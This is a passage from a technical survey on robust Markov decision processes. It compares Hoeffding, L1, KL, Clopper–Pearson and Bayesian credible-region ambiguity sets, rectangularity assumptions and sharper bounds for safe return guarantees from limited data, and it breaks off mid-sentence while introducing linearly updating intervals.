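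The experiments in that paper give an idea of how much each part matters by comparing Hoeffding sets, L1 credible regions and a method that takes a posterior quantile of the next value without building a region. Each policy's score is the 5th percentile of its expected return over held-out models drawn from the posterior. On an inventory problem with 30 states, the Hoeffding policy scored 0, the credible-region policy 370 and the quantile policy 458. On a pest-control problem, the scores were about −8,650, −5,610 and −3,100. Replacing the Hoeffding set with a credible region closed 81% of the gap between the Hoeffding and quantile scores in the first problem and 55% in the second. The posterior used for testing was built on the same data, which favours the two Bayesian methods. All three methods treat states separately, so the comparison can't show how much that lowers the score.

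The one-step problem in Petrik and Russell's 2019 experiments involves neither a union bound over state-action pairs nor a horizon. The credible regions still had no violations there, probably because they have to contain the whole vector. A set built for the one relevant value function violated the guarantee about 5% of the time, as intended, but the same approach had no violations on RiverSwim, which has several states and many steps. Some of the slack must therefore come from combining many states.

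### Assuming bad luck in every state at once

Rectangularity lets the adversary choose the worst vector in every state at once. But when each state has its own samples, estimation errors make some states look better than they are and others look worse, so the errors partly cancel in the return.

If a fixed policy spends an equal share of its discounted time in each of the 50 states, and the value function is also fixed, the error in the return is to first order γ/(1 − γ) times the average of the 50 one-step errors. This average uses 5,000 independent transitions, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds its deviation at √(3.0/10,000), or 0.017 of the range, with 95% confidence. The rectangular bound for the same 50 pairs is 0.19, nearly eleven times as large. Cancellation between the errors accounts for a factor of about 7.1, the square root of 50, and the union bound over the 50 states for the other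 1.5.

Few policies visit the states so evenly. If the process spends half its discounted time in one state and the rest evenly among the others, the bound on the return rises from 0.017 to 0.062, which is still only a third of the rectangular bound. If it stays in a single state, averaging across states does not tighten the bound at all. The calculation also applies only to a single policy fixed in advance, and a planner who searches many policies needs a wider margin.

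A rectangular guarantee also holds if the environment keeps changing within the uncertainty set, which has nothing to do with estimation error. Grand-Clément proves that, for compact convex sets that treat the states separately, an adversary who may pick a new model in every period can't push the optimal guaranteed return any lower than one who must keep the same model. This protects a user who expects drift, but it makes the guarantee more conservative than necessary for a planner who only lacks data.

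### Limiting how often the adversary can deviate

Several researchers have tried to restrict the adversary across states. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) proposed the "lightning does not strike twice" model, in which the system may depart from its nominal parameters only a limited number of times. Their k-rectangular sets of 2016 extend s-rectangularity, and Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, report that such problems can still be solved efficiently.

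The extra computation is easiest to see when the planner can observe each departure. The planner can then add the number of remaining departures to the state and plan as usual. A budget of five departures turns a problem with 50 states into one with 300.

This model suits occasional disturbances, such as equipment failures or unusual weather. It suits estimation error less well, because with finite data nearly every estimated vector has some error. A set that allows only five states to differ from the estimate will almost never contain the true model. To give a 95% guarantee, the set would need a small ball around every state's estimate, with the budget restricting only the larger errors.

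### Building transitions from shared factors

Goyal and Grand-Clement take a different route, in which all transition vectors are mixtures of a few common distributions:

p(s,a) = u₁(s,a)w₁ + … + u_r(s,a)w_r.

The weights u are known and add up to one, while the factors w₁, …, w_r are uncertain. With one factor for every state-action pair, this form can represent any ambiguity set, so it is intractable in general. The r-rectangularity condition therefore requires the adversary to choose each factor independently.

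Planning then alternates between two steps. The adversary finds, for each of the r factors, the distribution in its set with the lowest expected next value. The planner combines these r expected values using the known weights and picks the best action in each state. Most of the computation goes into solving r linear programs at each pass, and the total running time grows as rS³ log²(1/ε) for an accuracy of ε. The optimal policy can be deterministic, which isn't always true for s-rectangular sets.

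One test compared a factor set with an s-rectangular set on a machine-replacement problem with 10 states, two actions and 12 factors. Returns were scaled so that the best policy for the nominal model earns 100 in that model. When individual probabilities could deviate by up to 0.09, that policy's worst-case return was 90.0 over the factor set and 85.5 over the s-rectangular set. Optimising for the s-rectangular set raised the worst-case return over that set only to 86.6 and lowered the return in the nominal model to 97.8. Optimising for the factor set gave the same policy as optimising for the nominal model.

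These figures don't show that the factor set gives a tighter guarantee at equal confidence, because the sizes of both sets were chosen by hand rather than fitted to a required coverage. A result in Grand-Clément's later notes also casts doubt on the explanation. If rewards don't depend on the next state, as in this experiment, an r-rectangular set has the same robust Bellman update as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Linking the states therefore doesn't affect the guaranteed return, so the difference between 90.0 and 85.5 must come from the size and shape of the two sets.

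The reason is that the weights are never negative. A factor distribution that leads to worse states is bad for every action that uses it, so the adversary can do just as much harm when it has to make one choice for all of them. Coupling does help in the two-model example, because the value of p that makes one action bad makes the other good, so the adversary cannot make both bad at once.

Shared factors can still reduce conservatism by pooling data. Suppose the 250 pairs in the 50-state problem draw their next states from ten distributions, each shared by 25 pairs, and the planner knows which distribution each pair uses. Each distribution then has 2,500 samples, and the L1 set's one-step loss drops from 0.46 to 0.09. But if the weights that link pairs to distributions come from an approximate fit and are wrong, the set may exclude the true model however large the factor sets are.

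The computational advantage also depends on the rewards. Grand-Clément proves that when rewards depend on the next state, finding a fixed policy's worst-case return is NP-hard, even with a single factor. The best policy may need memory too. In his example with two states and two actions, the best policy without memory guarantees a return of −3.33 at γ = 0.9, while one that uses the state visited at period 1 to choose later actions guarantees −2.66.

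*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines s-rectangular and r-rectangular structure in (s+r)-rectangular sets. Some states share factors, while the adversary chooses separately for each of the others. These sets suit a planner who believes that only part of the system has common causes, and they cover cases that neither of the other two types can represent.

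### Using one budget for all states

The planner can exploit cancelling errors more directly by limiting the total error across states. It builds one joint confidence region for the whole model, so a large error in one state reduces the error allowed in the others. Behzadian and colleagues' safety theorem applies to such a region without a union bound.

If a policy visits 50 states equally often, and the errors in the states' expected next values are independent and normal with the same standard error, a rectangular set at δ = 0.05 allows an average loss of 3.1 standard errors per state. A joint region that limits the sum of squared errors allows 1.2, while a bound on the return of that one policy needs only 0.23. The joint region removes more than half of the rectangular set's loss, but it still allows about five times the loss needed for this policy, because it protects against every pattern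 of errors instead of only the one that matters for this policy.

The obstacle to using joint confidence regions is computational. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that these regions generally fall outside even the r-rectangular class and that Bellman-type equations typically fail for them. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* likewise describes the lack of a contracting update as the main difficulty. Schnitzer and colleagues show that any coupled set can be rewritten exactly as an MDP with shared parameters, but the rewriting keeps the coupling, so it doesn't make the worst case easier to find.

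Policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps, can still search for a solution without a Bellman equation. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) links the efficiency of the adversary's optimisation to how far the ambiguity set is from rectangular, and suggests that its regret analysis would need an extra factor for this distance. These methods can be expected to work least efficiently on the sets furthest from rectangular, which have the most room to reduce conservatism.

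## Sharper bounds that need no prior

Some researchers agree that concentration sets are too large but blame the crude inequalities used to build them. They would use sharper bounds and keep the distribution-free guarantee rather than add a prior. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) argue this in *What Are the Odds?* for statistical model checking, a branch of formal verification that draws conclusions about a system from sampled runs. They avoid Bayesian intervals because they can't justify a prior for a general system. They argue that better statistics and better use of known structure get more out of the same data with almost no overhead.

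### Exact intervals for a single transition

The number of times an action leads to one particular next state is a binomial variable, with k occurrences in n independent trials and an unknown probability p. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded variable and makes no use of this. The Clopper–Pearson interval does. For a permitted failure probability η, its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer occurrences would have probability η/2. Its lower limit is the value at which k or more would have probability η/2. In closed form, the interval is

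[ B(η/2; k, n − k + 1), B(1 − η/2; k + 1, n − k) ],

where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. The lower limit is 0 when k = 0, and the upper limit is 1 when k = n. The beta distribution enters only because its quantiles invert the binomial formula, so the interval needs no prior. It contains the true p with probability at least 1 − η, whatever p is.

Suppose a transition never occurs in 100 trials. At 95% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.036. Hoeffding's upper limit is √(log(40)/200), or 0.136. The ratio between the limits grows with more data, because the Clopper–Pearson limit shrinks like 1/n and Hoeffding's like 1/√n. After 10,000 trials without an occurrence, the limits are 0.0004 and 0.014.

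The improvement is much smaller for transitions that happen about half the time. With 50 occurrences in 100 trials, the exact upper limit is 0.602 and Hoeffding's is 0.636. Hoeffding's assumption of maximum variance is correct in this case, so the exact interval is narrower only because binomial tails fall off somewhat faster than Hoeffding's bound.

The union bound also reduces the gain. In the problem with 50 states and five actions, dividing δ = 0.05 equally among all 12,500 transitions leaves η = 0.000004 for each. After 100 trials without an occurrence, the exact upper limit becomes 0.123 and Hoeffding's becomes 0.256, so the exact limit is about half of Hoeffding's instead of about a quarter.

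Exact intervals can even give a worse result than the L1 ball if an action has many possible outcomes. In one example, an action has 100 recorded transitions, two to each of the 50 states, and the states' values are equally spaced. At this confidence level, the exact intervals let each probability fall almost to zero or rise to about 0.17. The adversary can therefore put all the probability on the six worst states, which lowers the expected next value by 0.45 of the range of v. The L1 ball around the same data allows a loss of 0.36 of that range.

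Meggendorfer and colleagues calculated how many samples each method needs to estimate every transition probability in a set of standard verification models to a given precision. Replacing Hoeffding's intervals with Clopper–Pearson intervals reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.28 on average, with a range of 1.20 to 1.44 across the models. Their calculation assumes the worst case, a transition that occurs half the time, so it understates the benefit for models with many rare transitions.

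Other popular intervals are narrower but don't keep the guarantee. The textbook interval based on the normal approximation has zero width when a transition is never observed, which amounts to treating the transition as impossible. The validity of the Wilson interval with continuity correction is disputed. Meggendorfer and colleagues list it as valid and use it in their combined results, but *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with their paper, classes it as unsound. Its coverage can fall short at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. A union bound over thousands of transitions requires such confidence levels, so Clopper–Pearson is the safer choice. Switching to it would sacrifice little, since the two intervals gave almost the same average improvement.

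### Using the variance of the next value

For a value function fixed in advance, Bernstein's inequality bounds the error of the observed average next value p̄ᵀv using the standard deviation σ of the next state's value. Writing L = log(SA/δ) and R for the range of v, the loss is at most

σ√(2L/n) + RL/(3n).

In the 50-state problem with 100 samples per pair, L is 8.5. If σ is a tenth of the range, the two terms are 0.041 and 0.028 of the range, so the loss is about 0.07 of the range. Hoeffding's bound for the same value function is 0.21.

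That calculation assumes the planner knows σ. An empirical Bernstein bound estimates it from the data and has to allow for the chance that the estimate is too low. The standard version, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, is

σ̂√(2L′/n) + 7RL′/(3(n − 1)), with L′ = log(2SA/δ),

where σ̂ is the sample standard deviation. With σ̂ at a tenth of the range and 100 samples, the second term alone is 0.22 and the whole bound is 0.26, which is worse than Hoeffding's. The empirical bound becomes the better of the two at about 175 samples per pair. With 1,000 samples it gives 0.035 against Hoeffding's 0.065.

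This helps explain why variance-aware bounds have improved results less than expected in some experiments. Behzadian and colleagues found in 2021 that Bernstein versions of their sets made little difference. Meggendorfer and colleagues advise against such bounds for single transitions, because they are tighter than Hoeffding's only when p is far from ½ and, in practice, only for large n.

### Bounding the value function that the planner actually uses

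The figures 0.21 and 0.07 don't apply directly to v̂, because the planner computes v̂ from the same transitions it uses to estimate p⋆ᵀv̂. If the process can return to state s, the data recorded at s affect v̂(s), which affects the values of the states that follow s. The errors in p̄ and v̂ are then correlated, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to the average p̄ᵀv̂.

Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, encounter the same difficulty when they analyse an algorithm that explores by planning with a model drawn from the posterior. The sampled model and its value function depend on each other, so a sharp bound for a fixed value function is not directly available. A bound that covers all value functions costs an extra factor of √S. They separate the part of the error that needs this wider bound. A similar split works for p̄:

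(p̄ − p⋆)ᵀv̂ = (p̄ − p⋆)ᵀv⋆ + (p̄ − p⋆)ᵀ(v̂ − v⋆).

The true optimal value function v⋆ is unknown but doesn't depend on the data, so a bound for a single fixed vector is enough for the first term. Only the second term needs a bound that holds for every value function, and that term shrinks as v̂ approaches v⋆. The theorem bounds average regret, the return lost while learning, only up to an unspecified constant. It therefore doesn't provide a safe return estimate, and a planner who wants one needs another way to handle the dependence of v̂ on the data.

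Sample splitting is the simplest. The planner computes a policy π and a candidate value function v from half of the data and then treats both as fixed. The other half gives a lower bound on p⋆ᵀv for each state-action pair that π uses. The planner subtracts from v a constant c, chosen just large enough that in every state

v(s) − c ≤ r(s,π(s)) + γ[ (lower bound on p⋆ᵀv) − c ].

Whenever the lower bounds hold, the right-hand side is at most the true Bellman update of v − c. Applying the true update repeatedly then shows that v − c is at most the policy's true value function. With 50 of the 100 samples held back and only 50 pairs to cover, the one-step margin is 0.26 of the range. Any difference between the two halves' estimates of the expected next value adds to this margin, and the worst state determines c.

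A covering argument uses all the data without splitting it. It places a finite grid over the possible value functions, proves a bound for every grid point and allows for the error from rounding to the grid. With ten levels for each of 50 values, the grid has 10⁵⁰ points, which raises the loss to 0.79, compared with 0.46 for the L1 set. Covering is useful only if a few numbers determine the value function.

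A leave-one-out argument creates that situation. For each state s, it considers a modified problem in which reaching s ends the process with a fixed payoff u. The value function of this problem does not depend on data from s, and it equals v̂ in every state if u equals v̂(s). The proof therefore needs a grid only over the single number u, and 1,000 grid points add 6.9 to the logarithm instead of the 115 added by the full grid. The argument requires the transitions recorded at s to be independent of those recorded elsewhere, and ensuring this takes extra care when the log consists of whole trajectories.

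The table gives the one-step loss as a share of the range of v in the 50-state problem, covering all 250 pairs. The Bernstein rows use an assumed standard deviation of a tenth of the range, and the leave-one-out rows use 1,000 grid points.

| Bound | 100 samples per pair | 1,000 samples per pair |
|---|---|---|
| L1 set | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Hoeffding, v fixed in advance | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Bernstein with known variance, v fixed in advance | 0.07 | 0.02 |
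| Empirical Bernstein, v fixed in advance | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Hoeffding with leave-one-out | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Empirical Bernstein with leave-one-out | 0.44 | 0.06 |

Of the bounds here, a planner can use only the L1 set and the leave-one-out bounds when v comes from the data and the variance is unknown. Sharper inequalities therefore reduce the loss from 0.46 to 0.28 with 100 samples and from 0.15 to 0.06 with 1,000. The proportional reduction is much larger with 1,000 samples, but the planner needs it less because the loss is already lower.

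Knowing how the states rank by value avoids most of this difficulty. Adding up the failure probabilities of every cut-off in the ranking gave a loss of 0.25. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Budde and colleagues recommend for estimating expected rewards, bounds the errors at all cut-offs together. Its one-sided form reduces the loss to 0.21. This result holds for every value function with that ranking, including one computed from the data.

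### Regions based on the KL divergence

Changing the shape of the ambiguity set is another way to take account of the variance. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) region contains every p that satisfies

Σ p̄(s′) log( p̄(s′) / p(s′) ) ≤ r,

where the sum runs over next states s′. For small r, the worst expected value in this region is about √(2r) standard deviations below the observed average, so the region costs little when the next value hardly varies. For a single transition that never occurred, a radius of log(2/η)/n reproduces the Clopper–Pearson limit exactly.

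Because the observed frequencies come first in the divergence, the adversary can give some probability to next states that never appeared in the data. If p came first, the divergence would be infinite for any p that did this, so the region would exclude every unseen transition.

A theorem supports putting the observed frequencies first in the KL divergence. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, study a single decision whose cost depends on one of d random outcomes, given n independent samples. They consider every continuous rule that turns the observed frequencies into a cost estimate for each decision. They require the probability that the true expected cost exceeds the estimate to fall at least as fast as e^(−rn) as n grows, whatever the true distribution is. Among the rules that meet this requirement, using the worst-case cost over the KL region of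 radius r gives the lowest estimate for every decision and every possible dataset. The same holds when the decision-maker uses the estimates to choose the decision.

The proof uses Sanov's theorem, which gives the rate at which unlikely frequencies become rarer as the sample size n grows. If a rule gives a lower estimate than the KL region does for some frequencies p̄, then some distribution p strictly inside the region has a higher cost than the rule's estimate. By the theorem, the probability under p of data close to p̄ falls more slowly than e^(−rn). The rule disappoints on those data, so it violates the requirement.

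This is a strong result because the problem didn't require the decision-maker to use an ambiguity set. But it doesn't show that KL regions are the least conservative choice for a robust MDP with a fixed δ. The radius r stays constant as the data grow, whereas a planner with a fixed δ wants it to shrink. The result also covers a single decision, not a sequence of decisions in which errors in many states combine over time.

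The asymptotic criterion also ignores any factor that grows more slowly than an exponential. Van Parys and colleagues do prove a finite-sample guarantee, which bounds the probability of disappointment by (n + 1)^d e^(−rn). With d = 50, n = 100 and a failure probability of δ/250, this requires a radius of 2.39. If all 100 recorded transitions went to the same state, the adversary could redirect 91% of the probability, compared with 46% under the L1 set. For such data, the KL region needs about 10,000 samples per pair before it is as tight as the L1 set. Most of the excess at n = 100 comes from the bound used to set the radius, since the usual large-sample approximation gives a radius of about 0.46. But that approximation isn't a finite-sample guarantee, and it is unreliable with two samples per state.

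### Intervals that remain valid under repeated checking

The confidence sequences of Kueffner and colleagues, which stay valid at every sample size, can be built in several ways. One construction resembles a betting game. To test whether a transition probability equals q, a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and predicts each observation from the earlier ones. After each observation, the stake is multiplied by

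(probability the gambler gave to what happened) / (probability of it under q).

If q is the true probability, the expected multiplier is 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the stake ever reaching 1/η is at most η. The confidence sequence excludes every q for which the stake has reached 1/η.

The gambler can use a prior to make predictions, and the guarantee holds even if the prior is poor. A poor prior only makes the stake grow more slowly, which widens the interval. With a uniform prior, the stake after n trials without an occurrence is 1/((n + 1)(1 − q)ⁿ). After 100 such trials, the gambler's 95% upper limit is 0.073, compared with 0.136 for Hoeffding and 0.036 for Clopper–Pearson. The Clopper–Pearson limit holds only at one sample size. With 50 occurrences in 100 trials, the gambler's limit is 0.655, slightly above Hoeffding's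 0.636.

The same game can test an entire vector of next-state probabilities, without a union bound over the individual transitions. The worst vector that survives the test gives each observed next state s′ a probability proportional to

(number of times s′ occurred) / (c + v(s′)),

with c adjusted until the vector lies exactly on the boundary. Low-valued states thus receive more probability than their frequency. A one-dimensional search finds c, so planning stays fast. Kueffner and colleagues call this method ValueTest.

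They compared 20 methods on standard verification models, repeating each run ten times. A method's score is the geometric mean, across models, of the number of samples it needed divided by the number the best method needed, so lower is better. The table gives the scores by type of inequality. In the "separate rounds" column, the program samples, recomputes all the intervals and solves the model again in each round. In the next column, it updates the bounds as it samples, with the failure probability spread over the sample sizes. The last column gives the score of the best purpose-built confidence sequence of each type.

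| Basis | Separate rounds | Continuous updates | Purpose-built sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 6.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Bernstein | 8.6 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Exact binomial | 5.9 | about 2 | 1.5 |
| Whole distribution (ValueTest) | – | – | 1.3 |

Switching from Hoeffding to Clopper–Pearson intervals in separate rounds reduced the number of samples needed by only 13%, while continuously updating Hoeffding's bounds halved it. Bernstein bounds did worse than Hoeffding's until purpose-built sequences replaced the cruder constructions. The previous best tool scored 50, which matches the 50-fold saving mentioned earlier. The saving is about 38-fold against ValueTest alone.

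These programs choose where to sample next, and narrower bounds help them focus on the parts of the model that matter. A planner with a fixed log can't choose its samples, so its savings are likely to be smaller.

### Removing impossible transitions

Most of the remaining gains come from knowing more about the system. Meggendorfer and colleagues assume the set of possible next states is known for each action. An action with one possible next state needs no interval, and an action with two needs only one interval, because the second probability is 1 minus the first. This rule alone saved about 5% of the samples on average. Knowing the possible next states also shrinks the L1 set, as in the earlier example with five possible next states.

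A planner that doesn't know the possible successors can learn them if it has a lower limit p_min on every non-zero transition probability. If p_min is 0.05, no state-action pair has more than 20 successors, and the chance of missing a particular one in n samples is at most 0.95ⁿ. In the 50-state problem, about 240 samples per pair are enough to identify all the successors of all 250 pairs with a failure probability of 0.025, which leaves the other half of δ for estimating the probabilities.

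Ignoring transitions that can't affect the answer reduces the number of probabilities to estimate even more. If the goal is to reach a target state, a state with one action that certainly leads there has value 1, so the planner doesn't need to estimate its other actions. If the process can keep moving between a group of states indefinitely, all of them have the same chance of reaching the target, so only the transitions out of the group matter. Merging some consecutive steps into one reduces the number of probabilities further.

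Meggendorfer and colleagues tested all their improvements together by measuring how much of a dataset they needed to match the standard method's precision on the whole dataset. They needed between 2 and 134 times fewer samples, and more than ten times fewer in six of nine cases. For a model of a network protocol, they needed 455 samples instead of 61,140. Better intervals account for a factor of only about 1.3 in their worst-case calculation, so most of the larger gains must come from structure.

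Some of these methods do not carry over to discounted returns. If the process can move freely among a group of states, those states all have the same chance of eventually reaching a target, but their discounted values can differ because some are further from the reward. Knowing the possible successor states still helps with discounted returns.

### Sharing data through common parameters

Parameter tying pools the counts of all transitions whose probabilities have the same formula and gives them a single interval. Transitions can share a formula because, for instance, they depend on the failure rate of the same component. With tying, the intervals' overall failure probability is divided among the distinct formulas instead of all the transitions. One betting benchmark used by Schnitzer and colleagues has 111,678 transitions but 2,613 distinct formulas.

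Tying doesn't help when formulas are related but not identical. In the Mars rover problem, suppose the chance of successful communication is θ₁ at one position, θ₂ at another and ½θ₁ + ½θ₂ at a third. If the data place θ₁ between 0.6 and 0.7 and θ₂ between 0.4 and 0.5, the chance at the third position must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, even if the rover has never been there. Schnitzer and colleagues combine all such constraints into one region of parameter values, then find each formula's lowest and highest values over that region. When the formulas are linear, each limit requires one linear program. The resulting intervals form an ordinary interval MDP, which standard robust planning can solve.

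The experiments used 100,000 sampled trajectories to compute 99.9%-confidence bounds on the value of the true model's optimal policy. The baseline intervals in the comparison below already use tying, so the improvement comes only from combining related formulas.

| Benchmark | Tied intervals | Intervals from the shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |
| Mars rover | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
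| Aircraft | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
| Engagement | 38.4 to 49.3 | 39.8 to 45.0 |

For the rover, the tied intervals can't certify any chance of success, while the new ones guarantee almost 49% from the same data. An approximation that takes less computation keeps only a separate interval for each parameter, and it can lose this advantage. On the engagement benchmark, it gave bounds of 16.6 and 5,422, far wider than those from tying alone. The better method requires solving two linear programs per formula, and it exceeded the two-hour limit on a model with 185,209 formulas.

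These guarantees depend on the formulas being correct. If they are, the parameter region is empty with probability at most δ, so an empty region is evidence that the assumed structure is wrong. A non-empty region doesn't confirm the structure, because wrong formulas can be consistent with the data and still exclude the true model. When the region is empty, Schnitzer and colleagues recommend returning to the intervals learned directly from the samples. Those intervals must come from the separate counts, since pooled counts rely on the formulas that the data have contradicted.

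## Bayesian credible regions as ambiguity sets

A distribution-free bound has to hold for every possible vector of transition probabilities, including those that anyone familiar with the problem would consider implausible. A planner with a prior can give those vectors little weight. Petrik and Russell therefore keep the L1 ball as the ambiguity set but make it just large enough to contain the required share of the posterior probability.

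### Sizing the ball from posterior samples

The planner first chooses a prior for the transition probabilities. The simplest choice is a separate Dirichlet distribution for each state and action, whose parameters α₁, …, α_S act like counts of earlier observations of each next state. Setting every αᵢ to 1 gives the uniform prior. If next state i occurs kᵢ times, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αᵢ + kᵢ, and its mean is those parameters divided by their sum.

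For each state and action, the planner draws many probability vectors from the posterior and takes their average, p̄, as the centre of the ball. It then measures the L1 distance of each draw from p̄, sorts the distances and uses their 1 − δ/(SA) quantile as the radius. This approximates

ψ(s,a) = the smallest ψ with P[ ‖p⋆(s,a) − p̄(s,a)‖₁ > ψ | D ] ≤ δ/(SA),

where D is the recorded dataset and p⋆ is random.

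The procedure needs only posterior samples, so the prior can be any model that standard software such as Stan can sample from. It also works for other distances without a new concentration inequality for each one. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) applies it to weighted L1 and L∞ balls, which let some next states deviate more than others.

The radius is an extreme quantile of the sampled distances, so its accuracy depends on the number of draws. Petrik and Russell use 1,000 per state-action pair and assume that the sampling error is negligible. The RiverSwim benchmark in *Learning to Act with Robustness* (Russel, 2021) has six states and two actions, so at δ = 0.05 the allowed failure probability for each pair is 0.0042, and the radius is the fifth-largest of the 1,000 distances. For the earlier problem with 50 states and five actions, 1,000 draws are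 far too few. The allowed failure probability is only 0.0002, but the distance for a new draw exceeds the largest of 1,000 earlier distances with probability 0.001 on average, which is five times as high.

### The safety theorem

With v̂(π) and v(π) again standing for the robust and true value functions of a policy π, Petrik and Russell prove that

P[ v̂(π) ≤ v(π) for all policies π | D ] ≥ 1 − δ.

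The proof follows the one for the Hoeffding set but uses posterior probabilities instead of probabilities over repeated datasets. The planner can therefore again choose any policy after building the set.

A credible region's probability of 1 − δ is conditional on the recorded dataset and the prior, so a wrong prior can make it meaningless. If the prior is acceptable, a planner who finds the guarantee too weak can collect more transitions and recompute it without dividing δ among the rounds, as long as the decision to continue depended only on the data already recorded. This works because the posterior is the same whether or not the planner fixed the sample size in advance. Fixed-sample Hoeffding sets lose their guarantee under this kind of repeated checking.

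### The three-state example

In Petrik and Russell's example, ten recorded transitions are split 3, 2 and 5 among three states. With a uniform prior, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 4, 3 and 6. Petrik and Russell draw the 90% region but don't state its radius, which can be calculated from the posterior. The table compares this radius with the Hoeffding radius, first for a single state-action pair and then with the allowance divided among three pairs. The last row uses a value function of (0, 0, 1), so the expected next value is the probability of reaching the third state.

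| 90% confidence, ten samples | Hoeffding set | Credible region |
|---|---|---|
| Radius, one pair | 0.94 | about 0.5 |
| Radius, three pairs | 1.05 | about 0.62 |
| Guaranteed chance of reaching the third state, one pair | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The true chance is 0.5. The Hoeffding set rules out almost nothing, whereas the credible region gives a bound that a planner might use. But the credible region is still more conservative than this value function requires. It lowers the posterior mean of 0.46 by 0.25, to 0.21. Lowering it by 0.17, to 0.29, would be enough, because the chance has a 90% posterior probability of being above 0.29.

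### Priors that share information between states

With a separate Dirichlet prior for each state-action pair, data from one state do not affect the posterior for any other. A hierarchical prior connects the states by treating their transition probabilities as draws from a common distribution whose parameters are unknown and have their own prior. The data from well-recorded states show how much the probabilities typically vary, and this narrows the posterior for states with few records.

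Suppose a machine can break down in any of 50 operating states, and one of these states has only five recorded steps, all without a breakdown. With a uniform prior on its breakdown probability, the posterior 95% upper limit is 39%. Now suppose the breakdown probabilities in the other 49 states are known to cluster around 2%, with a spread that matches a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 98. Using that distribution as the prior for the remaining state reduces its upper limit to 4.5%. This reduction assumes that the state resembles the others, which five observations can barely test.

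Sharing information also makes the balls for different states tend to exclude the true transition probabilities at the same time, which the union bound ignores. Behzadian and colleagues build their credible regions in the same way and call the separate treatment of each state and action a notable limitation. A planner could avoid the union bound by drawing complete models from the joint posterior and enlarging the balls until 95% of the models lie inside all of them. The set would still be rectangular, so the usual planning algorithm would still work.

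A prior can go further and list the possible models. In *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025), each location on a map may contain one of a fixed set of threat types. The credible set for a location starts with every type, and the planner removes types as sensor data make them implausible. The remaining types determine which transition probabilities the adversary may use. This can shrink the ambiguity set quickly, but if the real threat matches none of the listed types, the set may never contain the true model.

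### The 2019 experiments

Petrik and Russell compared credible regions with Hoeffding sets on two one-step problems and two full MDPs. They measured the average gap between the guaranteed return and the best true return.

On the one-step problem with five next states and a uniform prior, credible regions had a smaller gap than the Hoeffding sets. The improvement was much larger on a second one-step problem, which models a shop with five items in stock and no new order. Demand is normally distributed with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation of 1, and the prior for the mean is a normal distribution centered at 3.

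The shop's only unknown is its mean demand. After 100 observations, the posterior standard deviation of that mean is at most 0.1, so a 95% credible ball has a radius of at most about 0.16, compared with 0.36 from the Hoeffding formula. Adding stock levels to the model would not increase the credible radius. Most of this gain comes from assuming normal demand with a known spread, because 100 observations would usually outweigh the initial guess of 3. The simulation also drew the true demand from the prior, so the assumption was exactly right.

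The third problem is to control the population of an unwanted species, with 20 population levels and two actions, treating or not treating. The population grows by an uncertain factor each period until it reaches the environment's capacity, and treatment lowers that factor. The prior is an exponential growth model, so observations at one level also give information about the others. Credible regions again gave tighter guarantees than the Hoeffding sets. Russel and Petrik described the improvement in an earlier version of this experiment as modest.

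On RiverSwim, with a uniform prior over all six next states, the credible regions were only slightly better than the Hoeffding sets. Petrik and Russell attribute this to the uninformative prior. Their modified Hoeffding sets, which treat unobserved transitions as impossible, probably contributed too. If an action always leads to the same state, the modified set contains only that outcome and adds no conservatism. After 20 samples of such an action, the posterior mean still gives 19% of the probability to the five states that never appeared, and the adversary can increase that share. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a credible region with a uniform prior compares with a Hoeffding set that keeps its guarantee.

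### Why the violation rate was still zero

The credible regions had a 0% violation rate on the population model, as they did on the one-step problem and RiverSwim. The target was 5%, although the figure for the population model gives a confidence level of 90%, which would allow 10%.

A calculation for the one-step problem shows how such a low rate arises. Suppose 100 samples divide equally among the five next states, whose values are 1 to 5. The table shows how much each method lowers the expected next value at 95% confidence.

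| Method | Reduction in the expected next value |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding set | 0.72 |
| Credible region | 0.51 |
| 5% quantile of the posterior | 0.23 |

The posterior standard deviation of the expected next value is 0.14, so the credible region's bound lies about 3.7 standard deviations below the mean. The chance that the true value is below this bound is about one in 10,000, while the permitted chance is one in 20, so the most likely number of violations in 200 trials is zero.

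Replacing the Hoeffding set with the credible region removes about two-fifths of the unnecessary reduction in this example. The rest arises because the credible region, like a frequentist confidence region, has to contain the whole transition vector. The prior doesn't contribute to this slack, since the calculation uses the correct posterior. The slack tends to grow with the number of states.

For the full MDPs, Russel and Petrik list two further causes, the union bound across states and the rectangularity assumption. An informative prior doesn't remove either. It improves the guaranteed return by narrowing the posterior, but the guarantee can still be much more cautious than the narrower posterior requires. In work on larger problems, *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) similarly describes planning for the worst of several learned models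 as over-conservative, and instead uses a posterior over those models to set the level of pessimism.

### Linearly updating intervals

Suilen and colleagues take a different Bayesian approach, which replaces the single prior with a range of priors. Each transition starts with an interval of probabilities and a pair of strengths, which state how many observations the prior is worth at least and at most. After N trials in which the transition occurs k times, each limit P of the interval becomes

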